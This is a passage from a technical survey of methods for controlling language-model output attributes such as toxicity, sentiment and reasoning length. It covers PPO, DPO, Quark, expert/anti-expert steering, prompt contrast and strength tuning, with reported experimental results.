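Training can't change $Z$, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best possible model is therefore $\pi^*$, the target from the first section. Exact steering has the same target when the reward is $\log P(\text{attribute} \mid \text{text})$ and $\beta$ is 1.

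In practice the reward is often the probability itself rather than its logarithm. Fine-tuning then raises the probability of a text that certainly has the attribute, relative to one that certainly lacks it, by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. This is 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. With a logarithmic reward, the text that lacks the attribute would have a probability of zero.

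Steering and reinforcement learning make different errors even when they have the same target. Steering requires scoring unfinished text. Reinforcement learning needs scores only for finished texts, but it has to find weights that reproduce the target on prompts outside the training set. It minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is an average over the model's own output, so it strongly penalises text that the target almost never contains but only lightly penalises leaving out part of the target's variety. Ordinary supervised training minimises the divergence in the other direction, as Korbak and colleagues note, and therefore penalises a model for every kind of training text it fails to cover.

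#### PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used algorithm for this objective. It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The scorer rates each response, and the algorithm subtracts the penalty for diverging from the original model.
3. A value model estimates the reward to expect at each point in the text. The difference between the outcome and this estimate is the token's advantage, $\hat A_t$.
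4. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, within a limit.

The limit comes from the function that step 4 maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big]$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model generated the batch, and "clip" keeps this ratio between the two bounds. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, if a token has a positive advantage and started at a probability of 0.10, raising its probability above 0.12 does not increase the objective further until the next batch. This prevents one sample that scored well by chance from changing the model drastically.

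#### Feedback within a text

A single score says little about which words earned it. If a classifier gives "The soup was lovely but the waiter was rude" a score of −2, the algorithm needs many more samples to work out that "rude" was to blame and "lovely" was not. People could mark the relevant words, but at a high cost. Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, use a second language model for this in a method called RELC. The critic reads a description of the task, three worked examples, the finished text and, optionally, its score. It then marks the positive and negative passages. Each token in a positive passage receives +1 and each token in a negative one −1, and the reward for a token is

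$$r_t = \alpha_1 r_t^{\text{ex}} + \alpha_2 r_t^{\text{in}}$$

where $r^{\text{in}}$ is the critic's mark and $r^{\text{ex}}$ is the classifier's score, which only the last token receives. With the weights used for sentiment, $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.2$, "lovely" earns 0.2, "rude" loses 0.2 and the last token also receives the −2.

RELC needed fewer samples than PPO with the classifier's score alone, both when GPT-3.5 was the critic for GPT-2 Large and when Llama 2 7B marked its own texts. In the detoxification test with Llama 2, RELC also did better for the same amount of computation, including the critic's. Marking the same proportion of tokens at random brought no benefit, so the improvement depends on the critic finding the right passages.

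The marks also change what the model is rewarded for, because each extra positive word adds 0.2 to the reward even if the classifier's score stays the same. This could encourage longer praise. Cao and colleagues also note that the critic can't be very small and that, because it stays fixed during training, the model's texts become harder for it to judge as the model improves.

#### Quark's reward tokens

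Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, replace PPO's value model and advantages with control codes:

1. The model writes texts, and a scorer rates them. Text and score go into a pool.
2. The algorithm sorts the pool by score, divides it into equal groups (five for toxicity and sentiment) and gives each group its own reward token.
3. The model learns to predict each text after its group's token, with a penalty for diverging from the original model.
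4. The model writes new texts after the best group's token, and the cycle repeats.

After training, every prompt starts with the best group's token. This token stands for the best fifth of the current pool, not a fixed level of toxicity or sentiment, so its meaning shifts as the pool improves. Quark's penalty measures the divergence in the opposite direction from the objective above, so the formula for $\pi^*$ doesn't apply exactly.

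Training on the low-scoring groups as well as the best one apparently helps to keep the output fluent and varied. When Lu, Welleck and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on only the best group, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 3.5 to 1.4 percent. But perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9, and distinct-2, which measures variety in word pairs, fell from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspect that the model overfitted to the few texts in that group. A developer can delete the low-scoring groups' tokens before releasing the model, which makes it harder for someone to request toxic text.

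### Learning from preference pairs

People often find it easier to say which of two replies is more polite than to rate either one. Such choices can train a reward model for PPO, but DPO uses them directly. Rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ gives the reward for which a model $\pi$ would be optimal:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. DPO assumes that the probability of someone preferring one response to another is the logistic function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ of the difference in reward. It then makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising

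$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

for each chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$.

Before training, $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted probability of the recorded choice is 0.5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, raising that probability to 0.9 requires multiplying the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. Spread over two responses of 100 tokens each, this is only a factor of about 1.12 per token. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected response falls by a larger factor.

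A proof by Pan and colleagues explains the earlier result that chosen responses matter most. It shows that a training step does not change the probability of a good response if that response lies outside the range of the data. In a real network, training on similar responses would still have some effect on that probability, because the weights are shared. Even so, pairs of a rude reply and a slightly less rude one contain no direct example of courtesy.

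They tested this on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, using AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the quality gap within pairs about the same raised the score by 7 to 9 points. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses the same raised it by only about 1 point. In a third test, the model wrote the rejected responses during training. It scored 37.6 points on the larger dataset, almost the same as the 35.8 points from supervised training on the chosen responses alone.

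Mixing in rejected responses from the model itself helped mainly when the chosen responses were good. Adding 10 percent of such data raised the score from 34.5 to 39.4 with good chosen responses and from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones. These experiments measured general quality rather than a single attribute. For toxicity, Meng and colleagues argue that pairs are unsuitable because a classifier already supplies a score that reinforcement learning can use directly.

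### Building the steering into the weights

Since steering and fine-tuning can share a target, a steered model can also show an unsteered one what to learn. Meng and colleagues train an auxiliary model to estimate $R$, the probability that an unfinished response will pass a toxicity classifier once it is complete. With these estimates, the steering rule from the previous section gives a steered distribution $q$. Instead of generating text from $q$, they fine-tune the model towards it, with the loss

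$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, q)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model in training, $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary training loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the control. As the model changes, so do its likely endings, and the old estimates of $R$ become outdated. Training therefore repeats three steps: sample and label new responses, update the auxiliary model, and fine-tune the language model. Running the three steps at the same time, each with the results of the previous round, was three times as fast and worked about equally well.

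After five rounds of fine-tuning, Llama 7B produced toxic continuations for 10.9 percent of the ToxiGen prompts, down from 23.0 percent before training. The rate was 12.3 percent with reinforcement learning and 14.4 percent with steering by an auxiliary model of the same kind. These results don't prove that changing a model's weights controls its output better than changing its logits, because the fine-tuning used an auxiliary model that was updated over the five rounds, while the steering used one trained only once.

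A second experiment measured the effect on other abilities. Its training data was half ToxiGen and half Wikipedia text. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test with four options per question. The last column averages four commonsense reasoning tests.

| Version of Llama 7B | Toxic continuations (%) | MMLU (%) | Commonsense (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.0 | 35.1 | 75.6 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered text | 21.9 | 34.6 | 75.1 |
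| Reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 33.6 | 73.2 |
| Steered with an auxiliary model | 16.8 | 31.1 | 71.4 |
| Fine-tuned towards $q$ | 13.6 | 30.4 | 71.9 |
| Fine-tuned towards $q$ on ToxiGen only | 14.2 | 33.9 | 73.6 |

Every method lowered both scores. Guessing would give 25 percent on MMLU, so fine-tuning towards $q$ on all the data removed almost half of the model's margin over guessing. The version in the last row avoided most of that loss by penalising distance from the original model, instead of from $q$, on the Wikipedia text. The pattern was the same for Falcon 7B. The steered model also did badly, but its operator can switch the steering off for questions where toxicity isn't a concern.

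#### Passing the control on as text

In *UniDetox*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) use steering to generate training text that detoxifies several models. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 XL on hate speech, then generated text from tokens that were plausible under the original model and less likely under the toxic copy. Fine-tuning on this text also detoxified OPT 6.7B, Falcon 7B and Llama 2 7B, although they have different vocabularies. For Llama 2, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among 25 fell from 58 to 29 percent.

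Ordinary GPT-2 text was hardly toxic either, with an average score of 0.008 compared with 0.003 for the special text, so the absence of toxic passages can't explain much of the effect. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, training on the special text moves GPT-2's weights in the opposite direction from training on hate speech. Their argument doesn't apply to models with other weights, for which the evidence is experimental. Part of the effect may come from reduced variety. Llama 2's distinct-2 fell from 0.42 to 0.24, and 25 similar continuations are less likely to include a toxic one than 25 varied ones. With a lower learning rate, variety hardly fell, but toxicity fell only to 55 percent.

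#### Keeping an adjustable strength

Distilling a steered model usually fixes the strength of control. *DIAL* (2026) keeps it adjustable by training a small adapter to imitate steering at many strengths. The teacher is classifier-free guidance, in which one instruction-tuned model reads the partial text with and without an instruction such as "Write like Shakespeare":

$$\pi_\alpha \propto \pi_{\text{base}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;\pi_{\text{prompted}}^{\,\alpha}$$

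This method adds $\alpha$ times the difference between the prompted and unprompted logits, much as steering with an expert and anti-expert does. It needs no labelled responses, because the attribute comes from how the model already responds to the instruction. The adapter takes the instruction and $\alpha$ as inputs and edits the hidden states at one layer. During training, $\alpha$ varies between 0.5 and 2.

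For Gemma 2 9B, increasing $\alpha$ over this range raised the average rating for how clearly a response expressed a concept from 0.20 to 1.42 out of 2. The adapter kept 96 to 99 percent of the original model's throughput, while guidance kept 41 to 86 percent because it runs the model twice per token. However, the adapter gave less control than the guidance it imitates. On instructions that a program can check, such as "Respond in JSON", the adapter alone succeeded on 54 percent of prompts with $\alpha$ at 2, compared with 76 percent for guidance.

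Researchers also use steered teachers for reasoning. In *Steering the Teacher* (2026), steering a model directly left its average accuracy almost unchanged, but a student trained with a steered teacher improved more and needed no steering afterwards. *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation* (2026) steers a larger Qwen3 model with two smaller ones and trains it on the results. On programming tasks, the steered model did worse than the smaller expert model until the method boosted only tokens that at least one of the smaller models supported. Correct answers are easier to define than a polite tone, so these results may not carry over to style.

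### What else the training changes

Fine-tuning towards an attribute often makes a model less able because of the training text rather than the attribute. Llama 2's MMLU score fell from 41.7 to 36.3 percent after fine-tuning on Lu, Isonuma and colleagues' detoxifying text, and to 37.8 percent after fine-tuning on GPT-2 text chosen without regard to toxicity. GPT-2 XL lost almost nothing from either kind of text. Llama 2 and Falcon, the two stronger models that lost most, seem to have become worse by imitating a weaker model, so training text should be at least as good as what the model already writes.

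Fine-tuning towards one attribute can also change others. A classifier judged 51 percent of the ordinary GPT-2 text to be politically left-leaning and 23 percent right-leaning, compared with 45 and 30 percent for the special text. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues welcome the better balance, but a developer who wanted only to reduce toxicity would also be training on text with a different political balance. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, preference training on one dataset improved conversation but lowered accuracy on checkable instructions from 74 percent to between 67 and 73 percent, depending on the pairs. Training on the other dataset raised that accuracy slightly.

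Fine-tuning can strengthen the attribute it is supposed to help control. Meng and colleagues trained Llama 7B to recognise toxic language, using Jigsaw comments that were each followed by a toxicity label. The model got better at recognising toxicity, but it also learned to write such comments because the loss covered them as well as the labels. The average toxicity of its output rose from 0.315 to 0.344. Adding their penalty lowered toxicity to 0.288 and kept nearly all of the improvement in recognition.

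Fine-tuned weights, prefixes and adapters work only with the model they were trained for, and *DIAL* needed a separate adapter for each of its six models. Changing the model therefore usually means fine-tuning again, whereas a controller for logit-level steering can work with several models that share a vocabulary. The selected texts, preference pairs and scorers can be reused, so it makes sense to keep them along with the finished weights.

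## Working with few human labels or none

Liu and colleagues trained their anti-expert and expert on about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic comments, but a few hundred would have achieved most of the effect. They also trained pairs of models on five dataset sizes, from 40,960 to 10.24 million tokens, and used each pair to steer GPT-2 Large on 1,000 prompts. The smallest dataset was about 650 comments, less than 0.4 percent of the toxic set. Fine-tuning on it took about three minutes on one GPU.

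The toxicity measure is the highest score among each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over the prompts. In the main test, it was 0.53 for unsteered GPT-2 and 0.31 with the pair trained on all the data. The pair trained on the smallest dataset, 650 comments, did about as well as GeDi, which scored 0.36, so it achieved roughly three quarters of the full reduction. Larger datasets lowered toxicity further.

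Only 8 percent of the Jigsaw comments are toxic, so raters would have to read about 8,000 random comments to find 650 toxic ones. Searching for candidates with keywords or an existing classifier would reduce the number they have to read, but the controller would then learn only the kinds of toxicity that the search finds.

Steering with a similar number of labels had no effect on a subtler attribute. In *PreAdD*, Pei, Yang and Klein (2023) tried to reduce gender stereotypes in OPT 6.7B, a base model. Each prompt mentioned two people by occupation and stopped before a pronoun for one of them. They measured bias as the distance between the probability of a female pronoun and one half, averaged over 40 occupations. Steering with a FUDGE classifier trained on 792 labelled sentences left the bias at 0.201, the same as without steering. Pei and colleagues suspect that the classifier couldn't learn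 the attribute from so few examples. The classifier was also about a sixth the size of GPT-2 Large, which Liu and colleagues fine-tuned, so the number of labels may not be the only reason.

Liu and colleagues tested their fine-tuning baseline, DAPT, with only one amount of data, so their experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning needs more labels than steering to achieve the same effect.

### Learning only from unwanted text

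A team that has examples of toxic text but none of acceptable text can use the base model in place of the expert. The steered logits are then

$$\tilde z = (1+\alpha)\,z - \alpha z^-$$

where $z$ and $z^-$ are the logits of the base model and the anti-expert. As described earlier, this version greatly reduced toxicity but rarely produced positive text from negative prompts. The reverse direction failed too. With only a positive anti-expert, 94 percent of the continuations of positive prompts stayed positive, compared with 36 percent for the full pair. On neutral prompts, the negative anti-expert raised the positive share only from 50 to 61 percent, much less than the pair did.

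One reason is that text can avoid being negative without being positive. Another is probably the choice of prompts. A prompt counted as negative only if all 25 of GPT-2's continuations were negative. On such prompts, the base model and the negative anti-expert assign high probability to much the same words, so the difference between them is small. The table shows this with invented probabilities for the word after "The soup was cold and the waiter was", with α set to 2.

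| Next token | Base model | Negative anti-expert | Positive expert | Steered with anti-expert only | Steered with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rude | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| slow | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| lovely | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.97 |

In the toxicity test, the prompts were non-toxic and GPT-2 usually continued them harmlessly, so the base model was already a reasonable expert.

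Leaving out the expert also reduced variety. In the toxicity test, distinct-3, which measures variety in runs of three words, fell from 0.85 to 0.73. This may be because the formula triples the base model's logits when α is 2. Where the anti-expert gives all tokens similar logits, the tripling has the same effect as a temperature of one third.

### Labels written by a model

A capable language model can replace most of the human labelling. Ashok and Póczos describe a recipe that needs only a set of prompts and a written description of the attribute:

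1. The model to be controlled continues each prompt. In most of their tests, it wrote three continuations for each of up to 10,000 prompts.
2. A second model labels each continuation. They asked GPT-3.5 questions such as "is the text exciting as opposed to boring?", which it had to answer with true or false.
3. A smaller classifier trains on the labelled continuations and then supplies the scores for steering.

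People provide only the description of the attribute and a couple of labelled examples. For excitement, one example was a woman reading a book (false) and the other was the police arriving (true). A team can therefore control attributes that have no dataset, such as being understandable to a five-year-old, and can change the definition without collecting new human labels.

The recipe corrects domain shift because the classifier trains on the same kind of text it will score, this model's continuations of these prompts. The training data also has the same proportion of positive examples as the unsteered output, which is a drawback when the model rarely shows the attribute without steering. If one continuation in 100 is ironic, 30,000 continuations contain only about 300 ironic examples. Because steering changes the output, the training data matches it most closely at low control strengths.

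Ashok and Póczos require that the labelling model classify reasonably well. Random mistakes mostly weaken the steering. Suppose the labelling model mislabels 10 percent of texts at random. A classifier that should predict a 0.9 chance of positive sentiment after "delicious" and 0.2 after "cold" will instead learn 0.82 and 0.26. It still favours "delicious", but by a factor of 3.2 instead of 4.5.

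Systematic mistakes are worse. If the labelling model marks harmless African American English as toxic, the classifier learns to do the same, and more labels from the same model won't help. The mistake will also stay hidden if that model judges the final output. Ashok and Póczos avoided this by having people rate the results. Checking some of the labels by hand also helps. If a person agrees with 180 out of 200 randomly chosen labels, the agreement rate across all the labels is probably between 86 and 94 percent. Checking a separate sample for each dialect or subject would show whether the mistakes are concentrated in any of them.

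Fine-tuning can also use machine-made labels. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) describes SteerLM, a 2023 method that fine-tunes a model on texts with predicted attribute scores. Users can then request a level such as "positivity=7/10".

### Contrasting prompts

A language model trained on plenty of toxic text can continue in that style when prompted. Pei and colleagues' method, PreAdD, uses this ability to steer without labels or an extra model. At each step, it runs the base model on the text alone and again with a prefix in front. It then subtracts the first set of logits from the second, multiplies the difference by α, and adds the result to the first set, as *DIAL*'s teacher does. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary prompting with the prefix. Higher values exaggerate the prefix's effect, and negative values reverse it.

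Suppose a prefix that introduces positive text changes the probabilities of "delicious", "cold" and "salty" from 0.19, 0.51 and 0.31 to 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. Setting α to 2 changes them to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and setting it to −1 changes them to 0.07, 0.53 and 0.39.

Negative values of α are useful because base models respond badly to prohibitions. When Pei and colleagues added a sentence before very toxic prompts to say that the text was free of stereotypes, threats and profanity, the average toxicity of OPT's continuations rose from 0.375 to 0.441. PreAdD instead used a prefix saying that the text contained such content, with α set to −1, and toxicity fell to 0.299. FUDGE lowered it only to 0.355, although its classifier had trained on the toxicity scores of roughly 100,000 prompts. On randomly chosen prompts, PreAdD and FUDGE did about equally well.

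People labelled 400 continuations from each model and judged 44 percent of PreAdD's to be toxic, compared with 56 percent of the unsteered model's. The differences in fluency and relevance were not statistically significant.

In the sentiment test, the model had to write positive continuations of negative film reviews. It succeeded 14 percent of the time without steering, 37 percent with a prompt, 55 percent with FUDGE and 62 percent with PreAdD at an α of 2. PreAdD raised perplexity from 50 to 67.

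PreAdD also lowered the gender bias that FUDGE had left unchanged, from 0.201 to 0.157, by steering away from the prefix "The following text exhibits gender stereotypes." But the results for individual occupations suggest that it mostly made female pronouns more likely. Their probability rose from 0.28 to 0.51 for mechanics, which reduces the bias, but also from 0.70 to 0.75 for hairdressers and from 0.48 to 0.68 for salespeople, which increases it. It rose for 33 of the 40 occupations, including eight of the ten for which a female pronoun was already more likely. The average bias fell because most occupations started well below one half. A prompt can therefore introduce an unintended association into the controller, just as a labelled dataset can.

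In another version of PreAdD, the prefix is a toxic sentence similar to the prompt, taken from a bank of 1,000. Choosing the sentences for the bank required toxicity scores, so this version still depends on labels. It did slightly better than the written prefix on random prompts (toxicity of 0.122 compared with 0.134) but worse on very toxic ones.

*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) turns the same difference into a slider for users of Qwen3 8B. The slider has seven positions from 0 to 3, and setting it to 0 removes the attribute's influence.

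### An expert and anti-expert made from instructions

Contrasting prompts can also replace the two fine-tuned models in Liu and colleagues' formula. In *STEER-Away*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Trache (2026) ran the unchanged Llama 3.1 8B three times per token, once with the normal prompt, once with added instructions to be careful and respectful (the expert), and once with a description of a hostile, demeaning assistant (the anti-expert).

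The prompts came from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated the answers of language models. Trache scored each generated answer on six kinds of toxicity, such as insult and threat, and measured how far the scores were from those of the answer the user had accepted. At the highest strength, the expert and anti-expert together reduced this distance by 12.65 percent on average. The anti-expert alone, with the base model as expert, reduced it by 9.58 percent. The pair also did less damage to general knowledge, lowering accuracy on MMLU from 70.6 to 70.2 percent, while the anti-expert alone lowered it to 68.5 percent.

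One example shows why the expert helps. A user asked "why are fat people so lazy?" With only the anti-expert, the reply mentioned stereotypes but then offered reasons such as fatigue and inactivity. With both the expert and the anti-expert, the reply was that everyone is different and that people have their own reasons for being active or not.

These results are weak evidence that the method works. At the lowest strength, the distance grew by 9 percent with the pair and by 15 percent with the anti-expert alone. Trache suggests that weak steering couldn't overcome the model's usual preferences, but that would only explain why the distance didn't shrink, not why it grew. The perplexity of the answers was 3.23 without steering, about 2.72 with weak steering by the pair and 2.96 at the highest strength. Such a sudden drop with weak steering suggests that the steered and unsteered runs differed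 in some other way. The results also varied considerably between samples of prompts.

The method involves no training but still uses human judgements. Trache chose which kind of toxicity to steer against for each user by combining that user's ratings with scores from Perspective.

### Shorter reasoning from a small model

The best-tested example of prompt contrast controls how long a model reasons. In *DoubtLess*, Luo and Chen (2026) steered Qwen3 32B, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. A much smaller model, Qwen3 0.6B, processes the reasoning so far under two instructions, a brief one to go straight to the answer without rechecking and a verbose one to double-check every step. Its predictions under the brief and verbose instructions replace the expert and anti-expert in Liu and colleagues' formula, with α at 5. The small model can only reweight tokens that are already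 likely under the large model, and the steering stops before the final answer. At Luo and Chen's temperature of 0.6, even a slight difference between the two predictions has a large effect. If a token is 1.2 times as probable under the brief instruction as under the verbose one, its odds against a token that is equally probable under both increase by a factor of about 4.6.

On 528 problems in mathematics, science and programming, DoubtLess shortened the reasoning by 31 percent, and accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points from 70.8 percent. In a control experiment, Luo and Chen kept the sizes of the logit changes but applied them to randomly chosen candidate tokens. The reasoning length then changed by only 1 percent, so the shortening depends on which tokens the small model favours.

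Most of the text that steering removed came after the correct answer first appeared, where the unsteered model often repeated the same check. On one mathematics competition, the small model's two predictions differed seven times as much after that point as before it. Luo and Chen explain that a small model can recognise the start of another check largely by its form, even in a problem it couldn't solve.

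Asking the large model to be brief worked almost as well as DoubtLess for Qwen3, but not for two other model families. The request shortened the reasoning by 8 percent for EXAONE 4.0 and 14 percent for Granite 4.2, while DoubtLess, with a small model from the same family, shortened it by 25 and 40 percent. A more capable small model isn't necessarily better. When Luo and Chen used Qwen3 1.7B at the same strength, accuracy on one competition fell from 72 to 50 percent.

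Luo and Chen needed 30 competition problems with known answers to choose α, because they had to see when shorter reasoning began to cause mistakes. They didn't need anyone to label reasoning as brief or verbose.

### When prompts can replace labels

Liu and colleagues, Trache, and Luo and Chen all add a difference between two sets of logits to the base model's own, but only Liu and colleagues needed labelled text to produce that difference. Whether a method needs labels therefore depends on where its signal comes from, not on whether it changes logits. An and colleagues' table requires no training but can't be built without labelled texts. Fine-tuning can also take its signal from prompts, as *DIAL*'s adapter does.

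Prompt contrast relies on what the model learned during training. OPT had learned what toxic text looks like from ordinary training text, and instruction-tuned models have also learned from human examples and preferences. If the model learned the attribute poorly, contrasting the prompts produces little difference to amplify.

*PromptCD* (Bi, Ge and colleagues, 2026) includes one example where a false statement changes the logits enough for the effect to be amplified, and another where the change may be too small. The paper tested whether Llama 2 7B Chat would use false statements it was given in its answers. When told that the official language of France is English, the model still answered "French" to a question about a Frenchman's country. But the statement had reduced the lead of "French" over "English" from 7.1 logits to 0.5. Under PreAdD's rule, an α of about 1.1 would put "English"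 ahead. In a similar question about Spain, the false statement reduced the lead of "Spanish" over "Arabic" only from 2.0 to 1.3. Closing that gap would take an α of about 2.8, and Pei and colleagues found that text tended to break down above 2.5.

Reading level may give prompt contrast too weak a signal. When An and colleagues prompted base Llama models for one of three reading levels, the output matched the requested level 37 percent of the time for the 8B model and 29 percent for the 1B model, compared with 33 percent by chance. They didn't test prompt contrast itself, which might still detect a shift too small to change the judged level.

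A few dozen labelled texts are enough to check first whether the signal exists. The model computes the probability of each text after both prompts, and the ratio of the two probabilities should usually be higher for texts that have the attribute. If it isn't, raising α will only amplify something other than the attribute.

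## Setting the strength of control

Both steering and fine-tuning have a setting that controls how strongly they push the text towards the attribute. In steering, it is the multiplier α on the difference between expert and anti-expert, or the constant that SWAI adds to a logit. If the setting is too low, the text hardly changes, and if it is too high, the text becomes incoherent. The useful range differs between methods, so developers usually find it by generating text from the same prompts at several strengths, including zero, and measuring the attribute and the fluency each time.

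The curve shows how much perplexity rises with each further gain in the attribute. Suppose raising the strength from 1 to 2 lifts the share of polite replies from 60 to 80 percent and perplexity from 30 to 34. Perplexity then rises by 0.2 for each percentage point gained. If raising the strength from 2 to 3 gains only 4 percentage points and adds 10 to the perplexity, the rise is 2.5 per percentage point, and most developers would stop at a strength of 2.

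Liu and colleagues swept α from −3.4 to 3.4 for sentiment, using GPT-2 Large and 1,000 neutral prompts. Negative values reverse the roles of the positive and negative models. Sentiment and fluency changed smoothly with α. Liu and colleagues chose 3.2 and −3.2 because, beyond those values, the loss of fluency outweighed the gain in sentiment control. The sweep ended at 3.4, so it gives little evidence about stronger settings. They note that the best α depends on the use, since an advertisement can be more insistently positive than a friendly chatbot. The same method worked well for toxicity with α at 2.

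Too much strength can also lower the attribute score. When An and colleagues varied the strength of SWAI's bias on reading level with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 64.7 percent at 1.0 to 84.5 percent at 1.5, then fell at 2.0 and 2.5. They suggest that the over-steered text became less coherent, which made its reading level harder to judge. They conclude that the bias needs no delicate tuning for each task, but the increase from 1.0 to 1.5 raised accuracy by about 20 points, and they varied the strength for only one attribute on one model. Their main reported result is the peak, so they apparently chose the setting on the same test they used to report accuracy. Choosing it on separate prompts would give a fairer estimate.

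Small differences in a sweep are often noise. If 160 of 200 texts have the attribute, the true rate is plausibly anywhere from 74 to 85 percent. When two settings differ by only a few points, the weaker one is the safer choice.

### Why too much strength ruins text

*Air-Decoding* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "attribute collapse" for the rapid loss of fluency when control strength exceeds a critical value. In one example, DExperts steered GPT-2 Medium towards negative sentiment and produced output that included "waste of my time waste of your time waste of yours".

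They attribute this to an imbalance between words that express the attribute and words that make a sentence grammatical. Suppose that after "The painting", a positive model gives "good" a probability of 0.1 and a negative model gives it 0.01, while for "of" the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.05. Bayes' rule turns these into class probabilities of 0.909 for "good" and 0.375 for "of". Steering raises the class probability to the power ω, which favours "good" over "of" by a factor of 2.4 when ω is 1 and about 7,000 when ω is 10. If GPT-2 gives "of" 1,000 times the probability of "good", an ω of 8 is enough to outweigh that difference, and the text continues "The painting good".

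Air-Decoding reduces the imbalance in five steps:

1. Train two prefixes for GPT-2, one on texts with the attribute and one on texts without it.
2. At each token, run GPT-2 with each prefix to get two probabilities for every candidate.
3. Replace each probability $p$ with $-1/\ln p$. This keeps the ranking but narrows the gaps.
4. Use Bayes' rule to turn the new values into a class probability for the continuation so far, including the candidate.
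5. Raise that to the power ω, multiply it by plain GPT-2's probability for the candidate, rescale and sample.

In the example, "good" now has a class probability of 0.667 and "of" has 0.461. Offsetting the higher probability that GPT-2 gives "of" now takes an ω of about 19 instead of 8.

Lowering ω could give the same result for these two words, but unlike step 3, it can't treat likely and unlikely words differently. Without step 3, any word that is ten times as probable under the positive model gets 0.909 at the first token. With step 3, the word gets 0.667 if the two probabilities are 0.1 and 0.01, but only 0.545 if they are 0.00001 and 0.000001. Unlikely words, for which the two models' estimates are least reliable, therefore lose most of their influence. This may be why the remedy works, although Zhong and colleagues leave the reason open.

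Their measurements fit this explanation. At high strengths, they compared the 200 top-ranked tokens from the steered model, plain GPT-2 and the controller. About 10 percent of the steered model's tokens were on both other lists with the remedy, compared with about 1 percent without it. With the remedy, perplexity also stayed within a stable range as ω rose, instead of climbing.

With ω at 140, Air-Decoding reached 96.8 percent accuracy on sentiment with a perplexity of 26.7. DExperts reached 94.7 percent with a perplexity of 52.0, and GeDi 94.2 percent with 169.9. Zhong and colleagues ran GeDi with ω at 160, more than five times the value that its developers recommended and Liu and colleagues used, so the comparison probably makes GeDi look worse than it is. The remedy also has drawbacks. Distinct-2, the measure of variety in word pairs, fell from 0.61 to 0.55 as ω rose from 10 to 140. In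 detoxification, the version without the remedy produced less toxic, though less fluent, text.

The amount of labelled data limits how strong the control can be. With fewer than 500 film reviews per class, perplexity kept rising with ω despite the remedy. With more than 1,000 per class, perplexity stayed stable as ω rose. Accuracy stopped improving at about 5,000 reviews per class.

### Limiting where steering acts

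Restricting steering to a candidate set prevents some of the damage, depending on how the set is chosen. Suppose GPT-2 gives "States" a probability of 99 percent after "the United" and "lovely" 0.1 percent. If the expert's logit for "lovely" is 2 higher than the anti-expert's, and their logits for "States" are equal, an α of 3.2 multiplies the odds of "lovely" by about 600, so it would appear more than a third of the time. Liu and colleagues applied nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 before steering, which would remove "lovely" because "States" alone passes the threshold. A fixed set of 200 tokens could keep it. Zhong and colleagues used a set of that size, which may be one reason DExperts collapsed in their tests.

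SWAI's fixed set of 100 tokens could also keep "lovely", but its constant bias is too small to overturn such a confident prediction.

Steering can work with a small set of candidate tokens. Liu and colleagues had access to only the 100 most likely tokens from OpenAI's GPT-3 Ada. Without steering, 52 percent of prompts had at least one toxic continuation out of 25. Steering those 100 tokens lowered this to 11 percent.

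#### Varying the strength by position

A constant strength steers every word equally hard, even where the attribute doesn't fit naturally. *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a text that begins "The potato" and has to be about the military. Under strong steering by PPLM, GPT-2 Medium described the potato as "one of the world's first war weapons" and soon degenerated into "it was war war for war". Just before the first mistake, plain GPT-2's top candidates for the next word included "vegetables", "crops" and "fruits", and none were military.

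Their method, CAT-PAW, multiplies the control strength at each position by

$$f = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{w \in W} P(w \mid \text{partial text})$$

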